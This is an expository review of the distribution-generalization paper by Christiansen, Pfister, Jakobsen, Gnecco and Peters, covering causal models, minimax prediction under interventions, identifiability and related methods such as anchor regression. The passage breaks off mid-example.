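# A causal framework for distribution generalization (Christiansen, Pfister, Jakobsen, Gnecco and Peters)

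## The prediction problem and the causal model of the shift

A prediction method learns from training data how a response Y relates to covariates X, then predicts Y from X in new data, called the test data. Standard theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, but often they do not. This is called a distribution shift, and it can make a method predict badly no matter how much training data it had.

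Take a hospital whose doctors give higher doses X of a drug to patients who are more severely ill. Severity H, which nobody wrote down, also raises the level Y of a blood marker. With every quantity measured as a deviation from its average, let

```
X := H + N_X
Y := X + H + N_Y
```

where H, N_X and N_Y are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance one. One extra unit of dose raises the marker by one unit. A regression of Y on X over the hospital's records nevertheless finds a slope of 3/2, because a high dose is also a sign of severe illness. As long as doctors go on as before, no predictor based on dose beats this one, and its mean squared error is 1.5. Now the hospital adopts a protocol that sets the dose without regard to severity. At a dose of 4 the regression predicts a marker level of 6, the true average is 4, and the mean squared error rises to 6. Someone who had simply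 predicted Y = X would have an error of 2 at this dose and at every other. (The coefficients come from an example by Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, which has no hospital in it.)

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) studies which predictor has the smallest error in the worst of a collection of such changes, and whether the old records are enough to find it. The five authors are Rune Christiansen, Niklas Pfister, Martin Emil Jakobsen and Jonas Peters, all then at the University of Copenhagen, and Nicola Gnecco, then at the University of Geneva. They posted the paper in June 2020 as "The Difficult Task of Distribution Generalization in Nonlinear Models", and Christiansen's doctoral thesis of the same month, *Causal Inference in the Presence of Hidden Variables* (2020), reprinted it as a chapter. A revision dated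 September 2020 introduced the present title. *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* accepted the paper in 2021 and printed it in 2022. Several of the theorems show that distribution generalization is impossible without strong assumptions. The paper also supplies an estimator, NILE, for one setting where it is possible.

### Equations, interventions and a hidden cause

The two assignments above, together with H as pure noise, form a structural causal model, which has one equation per variable, giving it as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. An intervention replaces the equations of one or more variables and leaves the others unchanged. The new protocol is an intervention on X. It replaces X := H + N_X with, for example, X := 4, and keeps Y := X + H + N_Y.

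The assumption that the equation for Y stays the same is a substantial claim about the world. Christiansen calls this property autonomy. For example, how doctors choose a dose carries no information about how the body responds to it, so one mechanism can change while the other does not.

Severity is a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that affects both X and Y. Because of it, the conditional distribution of Y given X can change when the distribution of X does. Covariate shift, a common assumption in the literature, allows only the distribution of X to change. In the hospital example, the average marker level at dose x changes from 3x/2 to x, although the equation for Y stays the same. The distribution of Y given both X and H also stays the same.

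A hidden confounder also makes the effect of the dose hard to learn. Jakobsen compares the model above with one in which the dose has half the effect, Y := X/2 + H + N_Y. In this second model, H has variance 2, N_X is always zero and N_Y has variance 1.5. Both models give X variance 2, Y variance 6 and a covariance of 3. Because the variables are normally distributed, X and Y have the same joint distribution in both models, so no one could tell the models apart from records of dose and marker, however many there were.

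An instrument can distinguish the two models. Suppose the ward's supply A of the drug varies from week to week for reasons unrelated to severity, and the dose becomes X := A + H + N_X. If supply affects the marker only through the dose, one more unit of supply raises the marker on average by one unit in the original model and by half a unit in the rival. *Distribution Generalization in Under-identified Causal Models* (Peters, 2022) explains that in a linear model the true coefficient b satisfies E[A(Y − bX)] = 0. It is the only solution if the matrix E[AXᵀ] has full rank, which for a single A and a single X means that supply and dose are correlated.

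### The general model

Christiansen and colleagues keep this structure and replace the coefficients with functions:

```
A := ε_A
H := ε_H
X := g(A) + h₂(H, ε_X)
Y := f(X) + h₁(H, ε_Y)
```

Y is a single number, and X, A and H may be vectors. The four noise terms are independent of one another. The function f is the causal function, and ξ_Y denotes the last term in the equation for Y, h₁(H, ε_Y), which has mean zero. The exogenous variable A is observed, is independent of H and affects X, but is not used for prediction at test time. It can serve as an instrument. It can also be a label, such as the hospital a record came from, so the model covers learning from several sources.

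A model M consists of f, g, h₁, h₂ and the distribution of the noise. The analyst does not know M but fixes a class of models that contains it, for instance all models with linear f. F denotes the set of functions that the class allows for f. The training distribution P_M is the distribution of (X, Y, A) under M, and M(i) is the model after an intervention i.

The form of the equations restricts the joint distribution of X and Y only by requiring that f(X) and ξ_Y add up. In the hospital example, severity may raise or lower the marker but may not change the effect of the dose, so the model excludes a drug that works only on the very ill.

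### Two ways to describe what might change

No predictor can be good under every test distribution, so a theory must first limit which ones it considers. A common approach is to consider only those in a ball of radius ρ around the training distribution P₀. The ball contains every distribution P with D(P, P₀) ≤ ρ, where D measures how far apart two distributions are. If D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the ball contains no distribution that produces values unseen in training. It can contain such distributions if D is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one must move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other.

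Christiansen and colleagues instead use a set of interventions I, and the possible test distributions are those that the models M(i) produce. Some of these can be extremely far from the training distribution. If the hospital fixes every dose at 10, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the training distribution is infinite, because a dose of exactly 10 had probability zero in training. The averages of X and Y both move by 10, so a Wasserstein ball around the training distribution needs a radius of at least 14.1 to include this case. But a ball that wide also contains the distribution in which doses are unchanged and every marker level is 14.1 higher, and the one in which every marker level is 14.1 lower. No function can predict well under both, so every function has a worst-case mean squared error of at least 200 over the ball. By contrast, the predictor Y = X has a worst-case error of 2 over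 the set of interventions that fix the dose anywhere between −10 and 10.

The gain comes entirely from what the interventions hold constant. Jakobsen argues that for many applications it is more natural to treat test data as the result of an outside manipulation than as a small perturbation in a metric. That seems right for a change of protocol. But a small ball in such a metric allows slight drift in everything, including the response of Y to X, and the set of interventions does not, so someone worried about gradual decay of the whole system has reason to prefer the ball.

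### Kinds of intervention

An intervention on X gives it a new equation, which can include A, H, the old noise ε_X and new independent noise. Whether the problem is tractable depends on how the intervention affects H's influence on X.

A confounding-removing intervention makes X independent of H. The fixed protocol does so, and so does a randomised trial. Under a confounding-preserving intervention H enters X only through the same term as in training, h₂(H, ε_X). If every doctor adds one unit to the dose they would have given anyway, severity still affects the dose exactly as it did. An intervention can have both properties or neither:

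| New equation for X | In the hospital | Confounding-removing | Confounding-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| X := 4 | one dose for everybody | yes | yes |
| X := g(A) + h₂(H, ε_X) + 1 | the usual dose plus one | no | yes |
| X := ε_X | doctors' habits without regard to illness | yes | in general no |
| X := 3H | dose in strict proportion to severity | no | no |

Christiansen and colleagues call a set of interventions well-behaved if all of them are confounding-preserving or at least one is confounding-removing. One can also intervene on A, for example by doubling the ward's supply. This affects the dose through g and leaves the equations for X and Y unchanged.

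Interventions also differ in whether they extend the support of X, which is, loosely, the set of values that X can take. Suppose the recorded doses lie between 0 and 10 milligrams. A protocol of 5 milligrams is support-reducing because it produces no dose outside that range, while a protocol of 15 milligrams is support-extending. The distinction matters because data from 0 to 10 may not constrain the effect at 15 at all, which would make extrapolation impossible. With normally distributed doses, as in the opening example, every real number belongs to the support, so no intervention on X extends it. This helps little in practice because any finite sample has a largest dose.

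### A causal model that need not be true

Christiansen et al. say they do not need to know the right equations, which may reassure readers who distrust causal diagrams on the grounds that nobody does. They describe structural causal models as "technical devices" for generating plausible test distributions, which is also the ball's role. The model has to reproduce the training and test distributions, but its arrows may otherwise be wrong.

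Their Remark 1 shows how far this goes. Let one covariate be a cause of Y and another an effect of it:

```
X₁ := ε₁
Y  := f(X₁) + ε_Y
X₂ := k(Y) + ε₂
```

The general model has no arrow from Y to X, but this system can be rewritten to fit it. If we rename the noise ε_Y as the hidden variable H and substitute the equation for Y into the one for X₂, we get Y := f(X₁) + H and X₂ := k(f(ε₁) + H) + ε₂. Hidden confounding through H has replaced the arrow from Y to X₂. Both systems produce the same distribution of (X₁, X₂, Y), and any intervention on the covariates in the original system has a counterpart in the rewritten one.

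An intervention's counterpart in the rewritten model may be less convenient, however. If f and k are the identity, fixing X₁ at a value c is a clean intervention in the original system. After the rewriting it acts on both covariates, giving (c, H + c + ε₂), and Christiansen and colleagues class it as neither confounding-removing nor confounding-preserving. (This classification requires a class of models with unknown coefficients. If all the coefficients are known to equal one, the old X₂ minus the old X₁ is H + ε₂, so H enters only through the old term.) An intervention on X₂ alone carries over unchanged. An analyst who declines to say which covariates are causes therefore still has to say which changes to expect, in a form that holds after the rewriting, and it is hard to see how to do that without some causal knowledge.

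The framework excludes any direct intervention on Y, such as a new laboratory test that measures the marker differently, and any change in H, such as an influx of sicker patients. It also does not allow the new equation for X to involve ε_Y. Rewriting a shift to fit the framework can fail if a hidden variable lies on the path from X to Y, as when the drug causes an unrecorded side effect that changes the marker.

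### The minimax problem and Definition 2.1

For a candidate predictor f⋄ in F, the worst-case risk under model M is the largest mean squared prediction error over all the interventions considered:

```
W(f⋄; M) = sup over i in I of E_M(i)[ (Y − f⋄(X))² ]
```

The minimax problem is to minimise W(f⋄; M) over F. A function that attains the minimum is a minimax solution, and there may be several or none.

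The difficulty is that W depends on M, while the training data can at best supply P_M. Other models in the class may have the same training distribution and behave differently under the interventions. Definition 2.1 therefore requires one function that does well for all of them. The training distribution P_M and the class of models admit distribution generalization to I if for every ε > 0 there is a function f⋆ in F such that, for every model M′ in the class with P_M′ = P_M,

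```
W(f⋆; M′) ≤ inf over f⋄ in F of W(f⋄; M′) + ε
```

This means that the training distribution and the model class are enough to choose a predictor whose worst-case risk is arbitrarily close to the best achievable, whichever compatible model is true. The margin ε is needed because F may contain no exact minimax solution.

This definition combines two questions. The first is which function is best for a given model and set of interventions. It concerns W alone and would remain even if we knew the true equations. The second is whether the compatible models agree on a nearly best function. This is a question of identifiability, meaning whether the training distribution and the assumed class determine the target uniquely.

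In the hospital example, if nothing changes after training, the best predictor is 3x/2 in both of Jakobsen's models, and it can be identified from the records. If the protocol may instead fix the dose anywhere between −10 and 10, the causal function is minimax in each model, but it is x in one and x/2 in the other. At a dose of 10, the best predictions are therefore 10 and 5. Predicting 7.5 minimizes the larger error, but it is still off by 2.5 in each model, so every predictor exceeds the best achievable worst-case risk by at least 6.25 in one of the two models. Without the instrument, distribution generalization therefore fails in this example, even though the minimax function for each model is known.

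## Choosing the target function: when the causal function is the best predictor

An analyst who knew the true model M would still have to choose a predictor. The causal function f is the obvious candidate, because the equation Y := f(X) + ξ_Y survives every intervention that the framework allows. Whether anything beats it depends on the interventions. Christiansen and colleagues show how by splitting the risk of a candidate f⋄ into three terms:

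```
E_M(i)[(Y − f⋄(X))²] = E_M(i)[(f(X) − f⋄(X))²]         distance from f
                     + E_M[ξ_Y²]                        noise
                     + 2 E_M(i)[ξ_Y (f(X) − f⋄(X))]     cross term
```

The distance term is the risk added by departing from f. The noise term is the same for every predictor and every intervention. Only the cross term can be negative, so any gain over f must come from it. A gain is possible when X carries information about the hidden confounder H, because f⋄ can then differ from f in a way that predicts ξ_Y. For f, the distance and cross terms are zero, so its risk is E_M[ξ_Y²] under every intervention.

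### Shifts of bounded size

Let H and e be independent standard normal variables, and let

```
X := H + e
Y := X + H
```

This is the hospital again, without the extra noise in the marker. After training, every dose moves by the same amount c, so that X := H + e + c, and the analyst knows only that |c| is at most K. The candidates are the lines bX. The causal function has slope 1, and ξ_Y is H. With d = b − 1, the distance term is d²(2 + c²), the noise term is 1 and the cross term is −2d, which gives

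```
risk = 1 − 2d + d²(2 + c²)
```

Raising the slope slightly, from 1 to 1 + d, lowers the risk by 2d, because a high dose is still a sign of severe illness after the shift. It also adds d²(2 + c²) to the risk, which grows with the shift. The worst case is |c| = K, and minimising over d gives a best slope of 1 + 1/(2 + K²), with a worst-case risk of 1 − 1/(2 + K²). The causal slope always has a risk of 1, so its worst-case risk is higher than this for any finite K.

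| Assumed bound K | Best slope | Worst-case risk within the bound | Risk if the true shift is 5 | Shift beyond which slope 1 is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 6.75 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 1.42 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 7.21 |
| none (causal slope) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

An analyst who prepares for K = 1 and then faces a shift of 5 has a loss of 3.33, more than three times that of the causal slope. More generally, Proposition 3.4 of Christiansen and colleagues shows that a minimax solution for one set of interventions does at least as well as f, in the worst case, over any subset of that set. Outside the set it can do worse, and in linear models with shifts it can do arbitrarily worse. In the table, though, the slope for K = 1 still does better than the causal slope up to a shift of 2. Christiansen and colleagues recommend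 a non-causal solution only when there is reason to believe that the test interventions do not go far beyond the assumed set. They offer no test for which type of intervention one faces, and data from before a change could hardly provide one.

As K grows, the best slope approaches 1. Proposition 3.2 generalises this to several covariates. If F contains all linear functions and the smallest eigenvalue of E_M(i)[XXᵀ] is unbounded over the set of interventions, then f is the only minimax solution. This eigenvalue condition holds when the interventions can make X vary by arbitrarily large amounts in every direction at once. Random shifts of unlimited variance satisfy it.

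How far from f can a better predictor be? By Proposition 3.3, any f⋄ whose worst-case risk is no larger than that of f satisfies

```
sup over i in I of E_M(i)[(f(X) − f⋄(X))²] ≤ 4 Var_M(ξ_Y)
```

To prove this, let D² be the distance term under some intervention. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain from the cross term is at most 2D·sd(ξ_Y). If f⋄ is no worse than f, then D² ≤ 2D·sd(ξ_Y), so D is at most 2·sd(ξ_Y). In the example, this limits the distance term to 4. The bound is loose there, since the minimax slope has a distance term of 1/(2 + K²), which is at most one half. But it does imply that the choice between f and a minimax solution matters little when ξ_Y varies little. It also proves Proposition 3.2, because the distance between two different linear functions becomes arbitrarily large when X varies without limit.

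### One fixed dose changes the answer

Suppose the possible shifts also include one in which the hospital sets every dose to a fixed value x₀. Under this shift, X is independent of H, so the cross term vanishes and a slope b has mean squared error 1 + (b − 1)²x₀². Slope 1 still has error 1. If x₀ is not zero, every other slope has a larger error, so slope 1 is the unique minimax solution, even for K = 1 and even if the fixed dose is very unlikely.

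More generally, Proposition 3.1 shows that the causal function f is a minimax solution if the set contains at least one confounding-removing intervention. Under that intervention, X is independent of ξ_Y, which has mean zero, so the cross term is zero for every candidate and no candidate has a risk below E_M[ξ_Y²]. Every candidate's worst-case risk is therefore at least E_M[ξ_Y²], and f attains this bound because its risk is E_M[ξ_Y²] under all interventions. The argument holds whatever else the set contains, and f can be nonlinear.

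The proposition does not show that the causal function is the only minimax solution. If the protocol fixes the dose at the average, x₀ = 0, every slope has an expected loss of 1 under the protocol, because the slope does not affect a prediction at zero. With K = 1, a slope of 1.33 has an expected loss of at most 0.67 under the shifts and 1 under the protocol. Its worst-case loss is therefore the same as the causal slope's, but its loss is lower under every shift. The minimax criterion ranks the two predictors equally, although few hospitals would hesitate to choose the slope of 1.33.

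### Anchor regression

Computing the best slope for bounded shifts took the true equations. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, find the same kind of compromise from data, for linear models with an exogenous variable A. They split the residual Y − Xᵀb into the part that a linear regression on A predicts, written P_A(Y − Xᵀb), and the remainder. The anchor regression coefficient minimises

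```
E[(remainder)²] + γ E[(P_A(Y − Xᵀb))²]
```

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises residuals that are correlated with A. As γ goes to infinity, the solution approaches the instrumental-variable estimate, which is the causal coefficient if A is a valid instrument.

Their Theorem 1 shows that, for every b, the objective equals the largest mean squared error over a set of shifts in the directions in which A moved the system during training. If a single A enters only the equation for X, with coefficient m, these are the shifts v with v² ≤ γm²E[A²]. Anchor regression is thus minimax over shifts up to a strength set by γ.

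In their worked example, A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, X := A + H + ε_X and Y := X + 2H + ε_Y. The least squares slope is about 1.67, and the causal slope is 1. Anchor regression with γ = 5 gives a slope of 1.29, which minimizes the worst-case mean squared error over shifts of size up to √5, about 2.24. Under a shift of 1.8, the mean squared error is 4.66 for least squares, 5 for the causal slope and 4.28 for anchor regression.

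The user has to choose γ, so the warning in Proposition 3.4 applies here as well. The guarantee also does not cover directions in which A never moved anything. Within those limits, the method has weaker requirements than estimating the causal function. Christiansen and colleagues point out that it can find the minimax solution even where the data do not determine f.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues also let A act directly on H, which the 2022 framework excludes. In a second example, they shift H instead of X, and the causal coefficient does worse than both least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5, whatever the size of the shift. The same happens in the hospital example. If an influx of sicker patients raises H by 2, the causal slope has a mean squared error of 5, while the regression slope of 1.5 has an error of only 1.5, because the doctors' higher doses reflect the change. The causal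 function therefore protects against changes in how X arises, but not against changes in the confounder itself.

### Effects of Y that nobody manipulates

So far, interventions could act on every covariate. Often they cannot, and then a predictor may safely use more than the causes of Y. Suppose that Y := X + N_Y, and that a second laboratory test Z := Y + N_Z gives a noisy copy of the marker, with all noise variances equal to one. Predicting Y by X has mean squared error 1, while predicting it by (X + Z)/2 has mean squared error 1/2 under any intervention on X, as long as there is no intervention on Z. This does not contradict Proposition 3.1, because the set of interventions contains no confounding-removing intervention. Z contains the noise N_Y, so no intervention on X alone can make the pair (X, Z) independent of N_Y.

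Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, analyse this in a two-player game. A leader publishes a prediction function, and a follower then changes some covariates to suit their own aims. In their example, an insurer predicts claims from a car's safety features and colour. A customer can lower the premium by adding safety features, which also lowers the risk of a claim, or by choosing another colour, which does not. The leader knows which covariates the follower can change, but may not know the follower's aims. The main setting has no hidden confounder.

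The leader can use the "stable blanket" of Y, a set of covariates that Pfister and others introduced in earlier work. It excludes every effect of Y that the follower can manipulate directly, along with everything downstream of those effects. It contains the direct causes of Y, the remaining direct effects of Y, and the other direct causes of those remaining effects. The distribution of Y given the stable blanket is the same under all the follower's interventions. Kühne and his coauthors prove that, among predictors that avoid the excluded covariates, the conditional mean of Y given the stable blanket has the lowest risk under each intervention, so its risk is never higher than that of predicting from the direct causes alone.

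In the game itself, the follower's choice depends on the predictor. The stable blanket still does at least as well as the direct causes if the follower aims to maximise the leader's error, or to raise or lower the prediction subject to a penalty for making the change. For other aims, the direct causes can do better. In one of the paper's examples, they give the leader a risk of 2/9, compared with 1/4 for the stable blanket.

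Theorem 5 shows that using the discarded covariates cannot improve on the stable-blanket predictor's worst-case risk if the follower has strong interventions available. One version of the condition requires that for every possible intervention there is another that leaves the distribution of the stable blanket unchanged and under which the discarded covariates add no information about Y once the other covariates are known. Under this second intervention, no predictor has lower risk than the stable-blanket predictor, whose risk is the same under both interventions. The reasoning is the same as for Proposition 3.1, and Kühne and colleagues credit confounding-removing interventions as the inspiration.

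Their Example 7 shows how optimality fails without this condition. Y is a fair coin flip, and the follower controls X₂, an effect of Y. Another effect, X₁, equals Y if X₂ = 0 and is Y flipped with probability p < 1/2 if X₂ = 1. X₁ lies downstream of a manipulated covariate, so the stable blanket is empty and the best prediction based on it is the constant 1/2, with a mean squared error of 1/4. But X₁ remains informative whatever the follower does to X₂, because it differs from Y with probability at most p. A predictor that uses both X₁ and X₂ has an error of at most p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for p = 0.1.

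These results hold for every loss whose expected value is smallest exactly when the prediction is the mean of Y, such as squared error or, for a binary Y, log loss. The three-term split of Christiansen and colleagues applies only to squared error.

Kühne and colleagues also ran the game on a physical device, a light tunnel with a coloured light source and infrared and visible-light sensors at three positions. The leader predicted a binary Y computed from the first infrared sensor. The follower wanted a low average prediction and could choose among up to 49 settings that altered the two sensors at the third position. The follower could shift the predictions much only when the predictor used all variables, and that predictor had the highest error under large interventions. The predictor that used the light source and the two sensors at the second position had the lowest error for all but the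 smallest range of interventions.

That result does not fit the published causal graph of the device, under which the stable blanket contains only the light source. Independence tests on the training data also contradict the graph. The authors suspect a hidden confounder, such as background lighting, which would put the second pair of sensors in the stable blanket. A method called stabilized classification found this set without a graph, by searching for covariates whose relation to Y was the same in three training environments. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one device, and the experimenters chose which sensors the follower could manipulate.

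### Why causal features lost on tabular benchmarks

A large experiment by Nastl and Hardt (2024), reported in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, cast doubt on whether any of this helps with ordinary data. They took 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset had several domains; for diabetes, these were groups defined by race. For each task, they used published research to pick a conservative set of "causal" features and a wider set of "arguably causal" ones. They trained about 42,000 models on some of the domains and tested them on the rest.

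In all 16 tasks, models using all features had the best accuracy, within error bars, in both the training domains and the new ones. Models using the arguably causal features were more accurate than those using the conservative set in all 16. The loss of accuracy between domains was no smaller for causal features than for all features, and in 7 tasks it was significantly larger. In the five tasks with features that are clearly effects of the target, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains. Methods designed to learn causal or invariant relationships did not help.

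Bounded shifts partly explain this. In the hospital example, the regression slope predicts better than the causal slope for any shift below 1.41, and in Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features did better only after a strong shift. But mild shifts cannot explain why the causal models lost accuracy between domains. If the model of Christiansen and colleagues held, f would have the same squared error in every domain, however large the shift. Classification accuracy is a different measure and can change with the mix of cases, but the causal models lost as much accuracy as the others, which suggests that something besides the size of the shift contributed.

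The choice of features is one possible explanation. For two intensive-care tasks, the conservative set had 5 of 7,491 features. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models trained on the conservative set did little more than predict the most common label, so their accuracy varied with that label's frequency. The wider set removed most of the difference, and in 15 tasks its loss of accuracy between domains was indistinguishable from that of all features. But it contained 39 of 40 features for sepsis and 25 of 28 for food stamps, so in those tasks the comparison could hardly separate causal from non-causal features. Removing and adding single features, and sampling 500 random subsets per task, did not change the conclusion except in one task about students' answers.

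A model trained on causal features does not estimate the causal function if there is hidden confounding. In the hospital example, X is a cause of Y and the only covariate, yet an ordinary regression of Y on X has slope 1.5. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their causal features may be confounded with the target. Their result is therefore strong evidence against selecting causal features and then training as usual, but much weaker evidence about the causal function f, which their standard models were not designed to estimate.

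Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, reply that the confounder changes between domains, so non-causal features can help prediction as proxies for the confounder. In their simulation, Y rises with X within each domain, but a regression on the pooled data has a negative slope. Adding a covariate that carries information about the confounder improves predictions in new domains. Christiansen and colleagues exclude this kind of change, which also occurs in the example of the influx of sicker patients. Reddy and colleagues also report signs of hidden confounding in real tabular benchmarks. Their explanation fits the success of non-causal features better than bounded shifts alone do, but it does not rule out changes in the equation for Y, such as the differences in food stamp eligibility rules between American states, which they mention.

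Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two further reasons why methods based on invariance lose on benchmarks. The training domains usually do not determine which features have a stable relation to Y, and even the features that do have one may predict poorly in the new domain. They therefore consider an analyst who also has a few labelled records from the new domain. The analyst uses partial causal knowledge to list candidate feature sets, fits a linear predictor for each on the old data, and uses the new records to help choose among the predictors.

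This works only if the candidates' risks in the new domain differ by enough. With n new records, the difference must be of the order of the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by n. Below that, no algorithm can reliably match the best candidate. Kostin and colleagues show that in linear causal models large shifts produce large differences in risk, so causal knowledge is most useful when shifts are large. In the hospital example, after a shift of 5, slope 1.5 has a risk of 6.75 and slope 1 has a risk of 1, and a handful of patients with known marker levels would be enough to choose between them. After a shift of 1.5, the risks are 1.06 and 1. By the same scaling, it would take roughly ninety times as many patients to tell the slopes apart, but choosing the wrong one would raise the risk by only about 0.06.

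## Checking whether the training data determine the target

After choosing a set of interventions, an analyst still has to use the training distribution P_M alone to find a function that meets Definition 2.1. Christiansen and colleagues reduce this problem to three assumptions, which the analyst can check in order.

### Three assumptions

Assumption 1 is that f is identifiable on the training support, meaning that any two models in the class with training distribution P_M have causal functions that agree at every x in the support of X. The assumption doesn't hold for the hospital records without an instrument, because Jakobsen's two models fit them equally well with slopes 1 and 1/2. It does hold if the ward's supply A is an instrument and f is linear. It also holds for some linear models with non-normal noise and no instrument. If f is nonlinear and there is hidden confounding, A and its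 transformations usually have to provide at least as many moment conditions as f has unknown coefficients.

The causal functions must agree at every point of the support, because a protocol that fixes the dose at 4 puts all the test data at that dose. If F contains only continuous functions, agreement at almost every dose is enough.

Assumption 2 is that any two functions in F that agree on the training support agree everywhere. It holds for polynomials of a fixed degree if X takes enough different values. It also holds for differentiable functions that continue as straight lines outside the support, which is the class NILE uses. The training data cannot confirm that the true f belongs to such a class, since the claim concerns f at values of X that do not occur in them.

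Assumption 3 matters only for interventions on A. It requires g to be identifiable at every value that A takes in training or under the interventions. The part of X that does not come from A, ξ_X = h₂(H, ε_X), has mean zero, so g(a) is the average of X among records with A = a. If g is continuous, the data therefore determine it wherever A has been observed. Beyond that range, the analyst needs an assumption about how g continues, as for f.

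The conditions under which generalization is possible are then as follows:

| Intervention on | Values of X at test time | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, well-behaved set | inside the training support | 1 | Proposition 4.3 |
| X, well-behaved set | partly outside | 1 and 2 | Proposition 4.4 |
| A | inside the training support | 1 and 3 | Proposition 4.8 |
| A | partly outside | 1, 2 and 3 | Proposition 4.8 |

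### Why the assumptions suffice

Suppose all the models that fit the training data also agree on the distribution of (X, Y) under every intervention considered. Then the worst-case risk W(f⋄; M′) is the same for each of these models M′, so a nearly minimax solution for one is nearly minimax for all (Proposition 4.1).

It covers the confounding-preserving interventions in Proposition 4.3, because an analyst who knows f can simulate the test data. The analyst calculates ξ_Y = Y − f(X) for each record, averages X at each value of A to get g(A), and computes ξ_X = X − g(A). This gives the joint distribution of A, ξ_X and ξ_Y, which no intervention on X changes. A confounding-preserving intervention builds the new X from A, g(A), ξ_X and independent noise, so the analyst can generate new doses and compute Y as f of the new dose plus ξ_Y. The best predictor for the simulated data may well differ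 from f, but finding it still requires knowing f.

If the set contains a confounding-removing intervention, the analyst may be unable to simulate the test data. Under X := ε_X, for example, doctors keep their personal habits but ignore severity, and the old records do not separate habits from severity. Generalization is still possible, because the causal function is minimax in every compatible model (Proposition 3.1) and these causal functions agree on the support under Assumption 1. The condition in Proposition 4.1 is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

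Both arguments also apply to Proposition 4.4, because Assumption 2 extends f beyond the support. For Proposition 4.8, an intervention on A sets X := g(new A) + ξ_X. Once g is known, this is a confounding-preserving intervention on X.

Assumption 1 is not always necessary for interventions on A. We already know this for linear models from anchor regression. It is also unnecessary if A is a hospital label and the new patients come from hospitals already in the data. Since A is independent of H and the other noise, setting A to a known hospital produces exactly the distribution of that hospital's records. Generalization can fail for a new hospital, which may use doses that no hospital in the data used.

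### Three ways to fail

The paper pairs these results with three impossibility proofs. Each constructs models that fit the same training data but require different predictors.

Proposition 4.2 concerns interventions that are not well-behaved. Let all the noise terms be independent with mean zero and variance one, and let

```
H := s·ε_H
X := A + ε_X + H/s
Y := X + ε_Y + H/s
```

Here H is a severity score with standard deviation s, but only H/s enters the other equations. The training data are therefore the same for every s, and with A as an instrument they identify the causal slope, 1. Now a protocol sets the dose equal to the score, X := H. A predictor with slope b then has risk

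```
1 + (1 − (b − 1)s)²
```

Slope 1.1 has a risk of 1 if s = 10 and 82 if s = 100. The best slope, 1 + 1/s, has a risk of 1, but nobody can compute it from the records. The causal slope has a risk of 2 for every s. It is the only safe choice, because the risk of any other slope can be arbitrarily large, depending on s. Still, it is not minimax in any of these models, since its risk is always 1 above the lowest possible risk.

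Proposition 4.9 gives a similar result when f is linear but g can be any continuous function. In the earlier example of bounded shifts, let the dose be X := g(A) + H + e. If the hospital fixes its supply at a, the risk of each slope is the same as before, with g(a) in place of the shift c. If a lies outside the observed range of A, g(a) can be any number. An analyst who guesses that |g(a)| is at most 1 chooses slope 1.33, which has a risk of 11.7 if g(a) is 10. As before, the causal slope is the only safe choice but is not minimax, because the possible shifts are bounded in each model. The proposition requires ξ_X and ξ_Y to be correlated, as they are here through H.

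In the setting of Proposition 4.7, the data do not even determine the causal function where the analyst needs it. Let F contain all continuous functions, let the recorded doses run from 0 to 10, and let the new protocol allow any fixed dose up to 15. For any predictor f⋄ and any m > 0, some continuous function equals f from 0 to 10 and lies m units above f⋄ at a dose of 15. If that is the true causal function, the worst-case risk of f⋄ is at least m² above the best achievable. Since m can be arbitrarily large, no predictor has a guaranteed limit on its excess risk.

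### Bounds for doses just outside the range

Proposition 4.7 places no limit on how sharply f can bend. Suppose instead that every function in F has a slope of at most L in absolute value, and that every test value of X lies within a distance d of the training support. Two such functions that agree on the support can differ by at most 2dL at a test point, since one may rise at rate L while the other falls at the same rate.

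Proposition 4.5 turns this into a bound on risk. Let the set contain a confounding-removing intervention, let Assumption 1 hold, and let the analyst use any function in F that equals f on the support. Its worst-case risk exceeds the best achievable by at most

```
4d²L² + 4dL·sd(ξ_Y)
```

where the first part bounds the distance term of the risk and the second bounds the cross term. If every intervention removes confounding, the cross term vanishes and the bound is 4d²L². With L and sd(ξ_Y) both equal to 1, the bounds are:

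| Distance d | At least one intervention removes confounding | All interventions remove confounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

The noise alone contributes a risk of 1, so the guarantee is useful at 0.1 but barely useful at 0.5. A careful choice of predictor improves on the constants in the proof. If an analyst continues the function almost flat beyond the last recorded dose, the error is at most about dL rather than 2dL, which reduces 4d²L² to roughly d²L².

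For sets of confounding-preserving interventions, Proposition 4.6 bounds the excess risk of a function that is minimax under one compatible model when another is true. The bound is 12d²L² + 32dL·sd(ξ_Y), or 3.32 at d = 0.1 in the same units, which is too loose to be much use. A function that merely equals f on the support has a total risk of at most (sd(ξ_Y) + 2dL)², or 1.44, so its excess risk cannot exceed 1.44. Proposition 4.6 gives a smaller bound only if dL is below about 4% of sd(ξ_Y).

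### A predictor that is identifiable when f is not

Assumption 1 is hard to satisfy with many covariates and few instruments. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, construct a predictor for this case. They consider shifts in A only, and assume

```
X := BA + V
Y := f(X) + ξ_Y
```

where B is a matrix, f may be nonlinear, and A is independent of V and ξ_Y, which may depend on each other. B may have too low a rank to identify f.

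Their starting point is the control function, an established tool in econometrics. A regression of X on A yields V, and a regression of Y on both X and V then yields f(X) + γ(V), where γ(V) is the mean of ξ_Y given V. The difficulty is that more than one pair of functions may add up to the same sum. In their Example 3,

```
X₁ := A + V₁
X₂ := A + V₂
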